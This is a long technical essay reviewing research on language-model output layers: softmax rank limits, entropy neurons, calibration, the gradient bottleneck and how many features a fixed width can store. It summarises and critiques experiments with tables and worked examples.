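The 2023 tests used only GPT-2 and scored its output with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. Under strict truncation, the basis-aware method scored about two to three points higher than the matching cutoff at all four model sizes, for example 87.8 against 85.0 for GPT-2 small. With each method at its best setting, no method scored consistently higher than the others. In one comparison, human judges preferred the basis-aware text 43% of the time and the ordinary text 38% of the time.

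The result most relevant to the bottleneck is that GPT-2 XL's score rose as the method used more directions of the output matrix, even though the share of human text the method would reject was held constant. Finlayson and colleagues consider this direct evidence that the bottleneck causes errors, and suggest that developers see little need for higher rank because truncation already hides most of those errors. The result is fairly good evidence for GPT-2, but the method assumes that the final vector is optimal in every context, which no trained model achieves. Nobody has shown the same gain in a model several times as wide.

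### Missing rank flattens the distribution

The equation behind basis-aware sampling also indicates which way a rank limit should push confidence. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log p over tokens drawn from the distribution, and is zero when one token has all the probability. If the average output row is the same under p̂ and p*, then so is the average logit, and subtracting the logarithm of the softmax denominator turns logits into log-probabilities. It follows that

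H(p̂) = H(p*) + D

where H is entropy and D is the extra loss the model incurs because its distribution differs from the true one. D is never negative, so the best distribution that a rank-limited layer can produce is at least as spread out as the truth.

In the width-2 model with output rows at the corners of a square, the true probabilities are 0.7 for one token and 0.1 for each of the others. The final vector that minimizes the loss is (1.39, 0), which gives the first token 0.64, its two neighbors 0.16 each and the opposite corner 0.04. The model is therefore slightly underconfident about its top choice. A longer vector would give the first token 0.70, but would increase the loss by making the opposite corner even less likely.

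The same reasoning casts some doubt on the bottleneck as an explanation for why GPT-2 gave Paris 89% in the sentence about preferring Paris or Germany. If the two were equally likely and the parallelogram exact, the model's best option would have been to give each of the four related words about 25%. An exact parallelogram would explain why the model could not give Paris and Germany half each, but not why it gave Paris 89%.

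Trained models don't find the best final vector for every context, so they can still be overconfident in some contexts. But training also sets the overall scale of the logits. At the scale that minimizes the average loss, the model's average entropy equals its average loss on the training text, whatever the rank. An extreme case is a model that ignores the context and always assigns each token its overall frequency. This model is almost useless, but it is perfectly calibrated even though its table of log-probabilities has a rank of 1.

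### How entropy neurons lower confidence

GPT-2 small does not use all of its available rank, because its output layer barely responds to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the hidden state. Stolfo and colleagues found that the model uses these few directions to regulate its confidence.

Each neuron in the last feed-forward layer adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In the model studied, six of these neurons had unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so weights this large probably had some function. The six, known as *entropy neurons*, write almost exclusively into the directions that the output layer nearly ignores, its *effective null space*.

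They affect the output through normalization, the rescaling of the final vector just before the output layer. Suppose a model has width 3 and its output rows are (5, 0, 0) for token A, (0, 5, 0) for B and (0, 0, 0) for C, so the third dimension has no effect on any logit. Let normalization divide the vector by its length. (GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale and offset.) An entropy neuron now adds 12 to the third dimension:

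| | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in the stream | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| After normalization | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (0.31, 0.23, 0.92) |
| Logits of A, B, C | 4, 3, 0 | 1.54, 1.15, 0 |
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 72%, 27%, 1% | 53%, 36%, 11% |

The vector is now 2.6 times as long, so after normalization its first two components are 2.6 times smaller than before. The logits shrink by the same factor, so they are closer together, which flattens the distribution without changing the order of the tokens. Software can produce the same effect from outside the model by raising the *temperature*, the number it divides the logits by before the softmax.

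To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity, first letting the normalization scale adjust and then holding it constant. In the example above, holding the scale constant would remove the neuron's effect completely. Doing so made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. It removed only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, so entropy neurons in those models evidently work partly in some other way.

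The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. It is especially active in repeated text, where a model can usually predict the next token by copying what came after the same words earlier. When GPT-2 small read the same 100 tokens twice in a row, holding this neuron at its level from the first pass reduced entropy during the second pass by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron much less active, so it seems to respond to a signal from them.

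Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence without using the null space, by moving the prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. They measured entropy and loss, not how well the models' probabilities matched their accuracy, so the experiments show that these neurons control confidence but only suggest that they improve calibration.

A shortage of dimensions does not force the null space on the model. In a comparison of two 160-million-parameter Pythia models, the one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had the more pronounced null space. GPT-2 small loses less than 2% of its output rank to these directions. In this case low effective rank is part of how the model adjusts its confidence, and there is no sign that it worsens calibration.

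### The same neurons after post-training

*Post-training* turns a model that continues text into an assistant, and it often leaves the model overconfident. The maximum rank of the output layer can't explain the overconfidence, since post-training normally doesn't change the width or the vocabulary, but a change in the entropy neurons might.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared entropy neurons before and after post-training in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To identify these neurons, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights in each model's last feed-forward layer, then selected the ten with the most uniform direct effect on the logits. Eight to ten of these were the same before and after post-training, and the shared neurons' weights had barely changed. They concluded that entropy neurons cannot account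 for the differences in confidence between the base and post-trained models.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support it. The comparison covers only weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights could still become more or less active if post-training alters the layers that feed it. The selection rule may also have missed some relevant neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of the models in the study, the neurons writing into the null space had smaller output weights than most others.

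*DiCal* (2026) attributes the overconfidence of post-trained models to changes in their final distributions and in the way predictions develop through the layers. It fits a single temperature by comparing the model with its pretrained version, which improved calibration across a range of models and datasets. Dividing every logit by the same number leaves the rank of the logit table unchanged, so any miscalibration that a single temperature can fix was not due to missing rank. Some adjustment of confidence also happens before the output. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) cites work by Joshi and colleagues, who found that calibration on multiple-choice questions changes with depth and that late layers partly correct the miscalibration.

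### Remembered and in-context answers

The experiment with repeated text suggested that entropy neurons might keep a model from copying its prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They classified each answer as remembered ("France"), copied from the context ("Italy") or neither, then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activity and ran the prompts again.

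In Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1.0% of answers changed class, a larger share than for nearly all of 100 random sets with the same number of neurons. The shift was mainly toward copying, but most of it came from answers that had been neither remembered nor copied. Of those, 2.5% became copies, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. Only 0.4% of remembered answers became copies, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. Across five models, between 0.1% and 1.0% of answers changed class. In Mistral-7B, 2.2% of remembered answers became copies, but in GPT-2 none did.

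This mechanism should produce small effects. The model in this experiment always output the most likely token, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor cannot change which token that is. The changed answers must come from the neurons' slight direct effects on the logits or, in models whose normalization adds a learned offset, from a change in the offset's relative weight. The results also depend heavily on the value at which the researchers fix the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 0.5% of answers changed when the neurons were fixed at their average value, and 99.5% changed at an unusually high value. The higher figure probably reflects damage to the model more than the neurons' normal function. Entropy neurons influence the choice between memory and context, but they seem to change the outcome only in close cases.

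### Calibration as models get larger

The standard measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers typically estimate it by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. No published study appears to have measured how this error changes with the rank of the output layer or the width of the model. In the closest experiment, Godey and colleagues trained output layers of different ranks on frozen models, but they reported how well the models predicted text, not how well calibrated they were. The same setup could be used to test calibration. If the argument about the scale of the logits is right, low-rank layers should predict worse but remain roughly calibrated on average.

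*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) provides evidence on model size. Larger models are usually wider, but they also differ in many other ways. The paper compares the entropy of the text that models generate with their loss on human text, two quantities that should be equal. In base models, which have had no post-training, they are close at first, but entropy rises as the generated text gets longer, and the text becomes less coherent.

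This gap barely shrinks in larger models on text, though it shrinks much more on code. Across four model families, with sizes from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, the error was roughly proportional to the parameter count to the power −0.05 on Wikipedia articles and stories, and to the power −0.3 on code. A model 100 times larger would thus have about 20% less error on text and 75% less on code. The larger models are also much wider, so if low rank were the main reason for errors on unlikely tokens, one would expect a clearer improvement on text.

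Cao and colleagues offer a different explanation, which has to do with rare words. In their simplified setting, a model goes off track whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of generating such a token falls with the number m of training tokens as

m^(1/α − 1)

For text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because it keeps adding new rare words. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, close to the measured value. This accounts for the difference between text and code, which rank does not obviously explain. But this account is based on three datasets, and rank could still contribute to the errors in the smallest models.

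Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, reduced entropy and increased the loss on human text. The largest models had too much entropy before tuning and too little after it. A model can therefore go from underconfident to overconfident without any change in the dimensions of its output layer.

### The confidence of a whole answer

These measurements all concern the probabilities of individual tokens, but a user usually wants to know whether the whole answer is right. A model asked for the capital of Australia might begin with "Canberra" 40% of the time, "The" 35% of the time and "It" 25% of the time, and name Canberra in every case. The model then gives Canberra a probability of 100% as its answer, although no first token has a probability above 40%. One way to measure confidence in the whole answer is to generate many answers, group them by meaning and calculate each group's share.

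*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, considers calibration straightforward to measure and improve when the answer is a single token from a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice test. Free text is harder, and researchers are still developing ways to score confidence in a whole sequence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that base models should be calibrated on the meaning of their answers if they can easily predict the distribution of those answers from the question alone. Next-token training would then produce this calibration as a side effect. The argument does not cover reinforcement learning, which optimizes something other than next-token loss, and the paper predicts that such training can break calibration. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because the model may not be able to predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

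A rank limit that distorts the first token of an answer does not necessarily distort confidence in the whole answer. After "The capital of Australia is", only a few continuations are plausible, and a narrow output layer can usually divide the probability among them accurately. If the model puts 90% on "Sydney", the error more likely comes from earlier layers, post-training, or too little capacity to store facts.

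## What the output layer removes from the training signal

The output layer also matters during training, when information passes through it in the opposite direction. After each prediction, the training software calculates how every logit should change to make the correct token more likely. This calculation gives the *gradient* on the logits, with one number per token in the vocabulary. To adjust the earlier layers, the software must first convert these numbers into a change to the final vector, which has only d numbers. It does so with the same matrix, transposed:

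g_h = Wᵀg_z

Here g_z is the gradient on the logits and g_h is the gradient on the final vector. Godey and Artzi argue that computing g_h from g_z discards most of the training signal and slows down learning, an effect they call the *gradient bottleneck*. If they are right, a model could be slow to learn even probabilities that its output layer can express.

### A correction that two numbers cannot carry

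The four-token model from the first section has the output rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1) and D = (1, −1). With the final vector (2, 1), it gives C a probability of 61%. Suppose the next token in the training text is actually A. The ideal small change to each logit is then proportional to the target (1 for A, 0 for the others) minus the model's probability. Weighting the four rows by these changes and adding them up gives the change to the final vector, (0.08, −0.61), which in turn changes the logits:

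| Token | Probability | Desired change in logit | Change produced through the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | +0.78 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.61 |
| C | 0.61 | −0.61 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.08 | −0.08 | +0.69 |

A small step in this direction still reduces the loss, but it raises the logit of D, a wrong token, more than any other. The logits of C and D always sum to twice the logit of A, so no change to the final vector can raise A's logit while lowering those of both C and D.

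The lost part of the desired change lies in the *null space* of Wᵀ, the set of logit changes that Wᵀ maps to zero. (The entropy neurons' null space contains directions in the residual stream rather than logit changes.) In this example, 87% of the gradient's squared length is in the null space of Wᵀ and never reaches the earlier layers.

The output matrix itself receives the full gradient. Training changes each row by the desired change in its token's logit multiplied by the final vector, and this alone would move the four logits in exactly the desired proportions. But every context uses the same rows, so correcting them for one context also changes the logits in all others, except those whose final vectors are at right angles to the first context's final vector.

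### Why the update has low rank

Godey and Artzi's proof considers many contexts at once. If L = HWᵀ contains the logits for all of them, a small training step changes it by approximately

ΔL ≈ ΔH·Wᵀ + H·ΔWᵀ

Each product has rank at most d, so the whole update has rank at most 2d.

The desired update usually has a much higher rank. Suppose every token is the only observed continuation of some context, as "earth" might be after "down to", and pick one such context per token. In each row of the desired update, one entry is positive, all the others are negative, and the row sums to zero. The positive entry falls in a different column in every row, so the matrix has rank V − 1. For example, if a model gives each of four tokens 25% in all four contexts, the desired changes are 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere, and the rank is 3. In GPT-2 small, one step can change the logits by a matrix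 of rank at most 1,536, while the desired change could have rank 50,256.

So part of the desired update must be missing, but the proof doesn't show that it is large. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Godey and Artzi found that fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the logit gradient, although in a batch of 500,000 tokens, matching 99.9% of it took up to 30,000 directions. An output layer with the right 1,000 directions could therefore pass on most of the gradient.

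Trained output layers don't seem to find those directions. In *Gradient Bottleneck*, the notes that accompany their published models, Godey and Artzi report that the output layer removes 95–99% of the gradient norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and that the learned layer acts much like a random projection. The surviving gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.1–0.3 with the full gradient (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). For this kind of projection, the cosine equals the fraction of the length that survives, so the surviving gradient is about 10–30% as long as the original, and the reported percentages appear to refer to squared length.

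A random matrix would preserve on average d/V of the squared length, which is 1.5% for GPT-2 small, 1.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 4.5% for Kimi K3. So the measured loss is about what one would predict from the width and vocabulary size alone.

Godey and Artzi also looked at what remains of the training signal for single tokens in GPT-2 models, using the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." The correct token always kept the strongest signal. But the correction for "1907" also reinforced nearby years and the unrelated fragment "metry", and the correction for "May" also reinforced "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem".

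### Eight models with the same backbone

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each to measure the effect on learning. All had the same six-layer transformer, 4,096 dimensions wide, below the output layer. The output layer was a product of two matrices, and its maximum rank varied across models from 32 to 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of web text with a vocabulary of 49,152. The rank-4,096 model learned up to 16 times faster than the rank-32 model.

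| Rank of output layer | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Perplexity on LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 407 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37 |

The factor of 16 comes from comparing the lowest and highest ranks. Between ranks 1,024 and 4,096, average accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. Current large models are wider than 1,024, but they also have larger vocabularies. If the effect depends on the ratio of width to vocabulary size, gpt-oss-120b corresponds to a rank of about 700 in this experiment and Qwen3.5-4B to about 500, where the drop in accuracy is still modest.

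I don't think the notes are justified in attributing the entire gap to the gradient bottleneck. They reason that the shared backbone is equally expressive in all eight models, but the output layers are not. By the rough formula for random rows, an output layer of rank 32 can give accurate probabilities to only one token at a time, while one of rank 1,024 can do so for about 45. When Godey and colleagues froze the layers below the output in 2024, so that no gradient reached them, perplexity still got worse below a rank of about 1,000.

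The difference in parameter count explains little of the gap. The output layer has 1.7 million parameters at rank 32 and 218 million at rank 4,096, a difference of about a tenth of the whole model. The learning rate may have contributed more, since all eight models used the same one and the best rate could depend on the rank.

*Weight tying*, which uses one matrix as both the embedding and output layers, cannot explain the gap because none of the eight models used it, but it may affect learning in other models. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), gradients from the output side dominate the shared matrix early in training. This makes the matrix a worse input representation, and the early layers then contribute less to the residual stream.

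### A language with one word per text

Godey and Artzi's other experiment avoids the problem of unequal expressiveness. In their artificial language, SpamLang, every sequence consists of one randomly chosen token repeated 64 times, so the model only has to output the token it has just received. A width of 2 would be expressive enough for this, and these models had a width of 576, so limited expressiveness could not explain a failure to learn the task.

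The models increasingly failed as the vocabulary grew, across a range of learning rates and with or without weight tying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an ordinary model with a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens reached only 34% accuracy.

But enlarging the vocabulary without adding training also leaves fewer examples of each token. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, calculates that the largest vocabulary in the original experiment, 131,072 tokens, left about 4.9 sequences per token. Counting every repetition gives about 300 occurrences, but the model learns the same thing from each repetition.

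Murugan trained a very simple model on a fixed, shuffled pairing of symbols, keeping the number of training positions constant. Accuracy fell from 100% with sequences of length 1, which gave 128 separate examples per symbol, to 27% with sequences of length 64, which gave only two.

This is a serious objection, but it may not fully explain the failure. A shuffled pairing has to be learned symbol by symbol, whereas a model with tied weights could solve SpamLang for every token by passing the token's vector through unchanged. If the rows of the shared weight matrix were random, the token's own logit would be about five times as high as any other, even for tokens that never appeared in training. The tied models did no better, so training evidently didn't find this solution. It is unclear whether the compressed gradient was the reason.

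### Narrowing only the backward path

Murugan also ran a more direct test, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged and restricts only the gradient. The model computes its logits with the ordinary output layer, which also receives its usual update. The gradient for the layers below, however, goes through a lower-rank approximation of the matrix, rescaled so that its average size stays the same. Murugan compared this with an output layer of low rank in both directions and chose a learning rate for each condition separately. The numbers show how much the loss increased relative to ordinary training, averaged over five runs:

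| Model | Rank | Only the backward path restricted | Low-rank output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32, 256 possible bytes | 16 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| Width 32, 256 possible bytes | 8 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| Width 32, 256 possible bytes | 4 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| Width 96, 8,192 tokens | 48 | +0.059 | +0.180 |

Restricting the backward path harms learning, but it causes only a third to two thirds of the increase seen with a low-rank output layer. The estimate for the larger model is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.111 when we exclude the run that Murugan used to choose learning rates. Even this model has only 2.3 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of Godey and Artzi's models, so the proportions could be quite different in models as large as theirs.

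More importantly, the experiment removes directions that normally reach the earlier layers, so it doesn't show whether those layers would benefit from the much larger part of the training signal that normally doesn't reach them. Much of the norm may consist of corrections that the network could not make without worsening its predictions elsewhere. The same criticism applies to Godey and Artzi's finding that changing the logits directly reduces the loss far more efficiently than changing them through the final vector, because no network can adjust the logits of every context independently.

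The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the earlier layers still helps train the output matrix. When Murugan excluded it from the output matrix's update in the width-32 model, the loss rose by 0.63, more than in any of the low-rank conditions. Across 894 checkpoints from many small training runs, the size of the gradient that did reach the earlier layers did not reliably predict how quickly a model would learn.

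One of Murugan's controls seems less convincing to me. Murugan made the vocabulary up to 16 times larger by adding as many as 3,840 output classes that were never correct, and this did no harm. But Godey and Artzi's argument requires many tokens that are each correct in some contexts. A model can learn to give unused classes almost no probability, and they then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

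If the output layer removes useful information from the training signal, a second route around it should speed up training. Murugan tried several such routes, including a fixed random matrix and extra prediction losses at intermediate layers, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi had tried other fixes, such as pushing the output matrix toward orthogonality, and all of them slowed learning.

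### Letting the model point at earlier words

The most successful attempt at a second route changes the model's predictions as well as its gradients. In FineWeb-Edu, a common training collection, about 60% of tokens already appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context. The Copy-Paste models of Godey and Artzi can therefore predict a token by pointing at an earlier position. The final prediction is a mixture:

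p(v) = (1 − λ)·p_output(v) + λ·p_copy(v)

p_copy(v) is the total probability that the copying component assigns to all earlier positions containing token v. If "Canberra" occurs twice and the two positions get 30% and 20%, then p_copy for "Canberra" is 50%. The model computes the weight λ anew at each step.

The copying component computes one score per earlier position instead of one per token in the vocabulary. At the 500th position it computes 500 scores, so a vector of 576 numbers can carry back most of their gradient. In a model with 135 million parameters, the copying component preserved up to 85% of the gradient norm at early positions, while the ordinary output layer lost more than 99%.

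Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. With full attention, models with the copying component reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 times faster. When attention covered only the last 256 tokens, the largest model with the component did so twice as fast. The component adds only 0.5% to the parameter count at that size, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the speedup.

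In the first of two tests of this diagnosis, they kept the copying component but blocked its gradient from reaching the layers below. About a quarter of the improvement remained (0.008 instead of 0.031 in loss per token), so most of the benefit comes from how the extra gradient trains those layers. However, almost any new component would work less well under this restriction, because the layers below could not learn the features it needs. Attributing the benefit to the bottleneck would also require showing that an equally relevant signal helps less when sent through the ordinary output layer.

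Second, they trained models on bytes instead of tokens. With 257 possible outputs and a width of 576, the output layer can return the entire gradient, and the copying component no longer improved the loss, as the diagnosis predicts. But a byte-level model also has no softmax bottleneck, and copying a word byte by byte is a different task from choosing it from 49,152 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which change removed the gain.

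The copying models also predicted tokens better when they hardly used the copying component. Godey and Artzi take this as a sign of better-trained layers. Another possibility is that the layers had more capacity for other tasks. In one test, the 1.7-billion-parameter copying models had only 4 *induction heads*, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. All these models used weight tying, so the additional gradient might have offset some of the side effects of tying.

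The copying models solve SpamLang at every vocabulary size, but this is weak evidence about gradients, because a model that can copy the previous token doesn't have to learn anything about individual tokens.

### Spelling tokens as short codes

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the choice among all tokens with a series of smaller choices. Each token has a unique code, such as (12, 40, 56) for "cat" and (99, 40, 3) for "map". The model predicts the parts of the code one after another, and a token's probability is proportional to the product of the probabilities of its parts. In the main version, a code has four parts, each with 16,384 possible values. Tokens that share a part, as "cat" and "map" share the 40, also share some parameters.

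At 1 billion parameters, this model scored 35.3% on LAMBADA, compared with 30.4% for a standard model and 30.7% for one with two extra layers. At 3 billion, it scored 37.3% and the standard model scored 28.6%. The standard model did worse at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, despite the same amount of training data, so I suspect the larger one was poorly tuned. Each model was trained only once.

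Xue and colleagues attribute their results to the higher rank of the log-probabilities, an explanation based on expressiveness. They did not measure gradients. Neither the expressiveness explanation nor the gradient explanation fits their smallest models well. The 100-million-parameter models are the narrowest, so they should have benefited most, but at that size a standard model with four extra layers did better on most tasks. Xue and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble distinguishing tokens with similar codes.

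### Rare words and near misses

The gradient bottleneck should be most harmful for rare tokens. Random distortions largely average out over the many corrections a common token receives during training, but a rare token receives few. If each correction also reinforces related tokens, the model should learn the general category before the exact word. It might learn that someone was born in the early 1900s long before it reliably gives 1907. Users would see dates and names that are nearly right. A wider model with the same number of parameters should need fewer examples to get them right.

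Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly. SpamLang draws all tokens equally often. Xue and colleagues compared their models' similarity ratings for pairs of words, at least one of them rare, with human ratings. In the second-to-last layer, the rank correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the deeper standard model. In the last layer, one measure of correlation was higher and another was lower. Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement to parameter sharing between tokens. Their test doesn't measure how many examples a model needs to learn a word.

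Godey and Artzi have published checkpoints from several stages of training for their eight models, so researchers could check whether a low output rank delays the learning of rare tokens more than common ones. Such a delay could come from the loss of training signal or from the output layer being less expressive, which should also make rare tokens harder to predict. Murugan's method restricts only the backward path, so it could distinguish the two causes if researchers applied it to larger models and measured the loss on rare and common tokens separately.

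## How many features a fixed width can hold

An output layer scores a known number of tokens, but nobody knows how many features a language model keeps in its residual stream. A vector can carry more features than it has dimensions if few of the features are active at once, as the example of three arrows in a plane showed. How many more depends on how often the features are active, how much error is acceptable, and how the rest of the network reads the vector.

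### When features begin to share dimensions

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues are small enough for a researcher to inspect every feature's direction. The input is a list x of feature values, each of which is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector with a matrix W and then tries to reconstruct it:

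x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains a learned offset, or bias, for each feature. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on features the experimenters designate as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the network keeps more features as sparsity increases. If every feature is always active, it gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it keeps all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never keep more features than they have dimensions.

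Keeping an extra feature reduces the error whenever that feature is active, but it also causes interference. Without the ReLU, the interference always adds at least as much error as the extra feature removes. With the ReLU, negative false readings add no error, as with the three arrows. A negative bias can suppress small positive ones, although it also weakens the true signal. Interference then adds error mainly when overlapping features are active together. If two features are independent and each is active 1% of the time, both are active in an average of one in 10,000 inputs.

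A slight change in sparsity or importance can make the network switch abruptly from dropping a feature to storing it in superposition, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change. Because they varied the sparsity themselves and could see the resulting overlaps, there is little doubt about the cause in these networks. They considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

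### Two features in one number

Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example. Two independent features each have the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The best linear reading of the first feature is h/2 + p. For p = 0.01, the readings of the first feature are:

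| Active features | Stored number | ReLU reading | Best linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active. Its accuracy can be measured with R², a standard measure of the share of a feature's variance that the reading accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for always guessing the average. The ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The linear reading's R² is 1/2 no matter how rare the features are, because the other feature always contributes half of the variance in h.

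Sharing the dimension also gives a lower error than reserving it for one feature. If the network stored only the first feature and always read the second as zero, its expected squared error would be p, while the shared code's is 2p². At p = 0.01, the shared code's error is 50 times smaller.

A mediocre score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is missing from the vector, because the model's next layer may be able to recover the feature almost perfectly. The same caveat applies to probes for dishonesty.

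### Reading 20 features out of a million

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how wide a vector must be for linear reading to work. They consider m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of which are active at once. Each feature has one fixed reading vector, whose product with the stored vector must be within ε of the feature's true value for every possible combination of k active features.

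A width of order k² log m is provably enough to hold m features when at most k are active at once. The proof gives each feature a random direction with entries of ±1/√d, where d is the width. Once d is of order (k/ε)² log m, it is likely that no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, in which case k active features together can shift a reading by at most ε.

They also prove that no other arrangement can do much better. If the vector is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k. There are therefore many such pairs, and some feature has at least 2k others disturbing it. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and activating those k produces an error larger than ε.

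The requirement is much smaller if the decoder can search for a sparse set of feature values that would produce the stored vector. In *compressed sensing*, a field of mathematics that developed this approach in the 2000s, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery. Taking natural logarithms and dropping all constants, the formulas give:

| Decoder | Order of the width | k = 20, m = 1,000,000 | k = 40, m = 1,000,000 |
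|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 5,500 | 22,100 |
| Linear, necessary | (k² / log k) · log(m/k) | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Sparse optimization, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 220 | 400 |

These numbers show how the requirements grow, but they are not estimates of the width a real model needs. With constants included, the random construction needs about 88,000 dimensions for k = 20 and an error of up to 0.5, which is about twelve times the width of Kimi K3. The lower bound applies only to error tolerances above 0.2 when 20 features out of a million are active.

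The required width depends far more on k, the number of features active at once, than on m, the number available. Raising m from a million to a billion multiplies k² log m by only 1.5, so a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its width. The toy models may have behaved differently, storing only twice as many features at twice the width, because each feature was active with a fixed probability, so storing more features also meant having more active at once.

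Requiring the reading to work for every combination of features accounts for much of the width needed. Suppose 20 features are active at strength 1 and all directions are random. An inactive feature's false reading then has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the width. This is about 0.05 at the width of Kimi K3. With around 2,200 dimensions, the largest of a million false readings would typically stay below 0.5, so a simple threshold would separate active from inactive features in most cases. By this rough estimate, the width needed grows only in proportion to k. However, features of real text are not random, and someone trying to make a model fail can search for combinations that the threshold misreads.

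Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to yes-or-no features and conclude that adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to each reading hardly helps. This is compatible with the example of two features in one number because the two results use different standards. The ReLU decoder in that example fails when both features are active. These failures are too rare to affect its R² much, but they violate a guarantee that covers all pairs.

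Their analysis also distinguishes the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction along which another layer reads it. For accurate reading, a feature's writing direction must be nearly at right angles to the other features' reading directions, but the writing directions can overlap heavily with one another. A feature's own reading and writing directions can even be almost at right angles if the vectors are allowed to be long enough. The direction a probe finds may therefore not be the one that strengthens the feature when added to the stream.

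### Why computing takes more room than storing

A language model also has to derive new features from the ones it stores. For example, it might combine "asks for a capital" and "mentions Australia" into "asks for the capital of Australia". Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must compute a given list of such AND combinations. If few features are active at once, storing m yes-or-no results requires a width of order log m. Computing them with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision requires a width of at least order √(m log m).

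This follows from counting the possible lists. A million results can appear in 1,000,000! different orders, and specifying one order takes about 18 million bits, which the network's weights have to store. At one bit per weight, a single square matrix would need a width of about 4,300 to hold them. In this argument, the limit is parameter storage, and width matters because it determines how many parameters each layer has.

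The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to implement any such list, and a more regular function may need less. Hänni and colleagues proved that one layer can compute all pairwise ANDs of its m inputs using a number of neurons that grows as the eighth power of log m. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives an approximate AND for that pair. The required width is small compared with m only when m is enormous. For a million inputs, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion.

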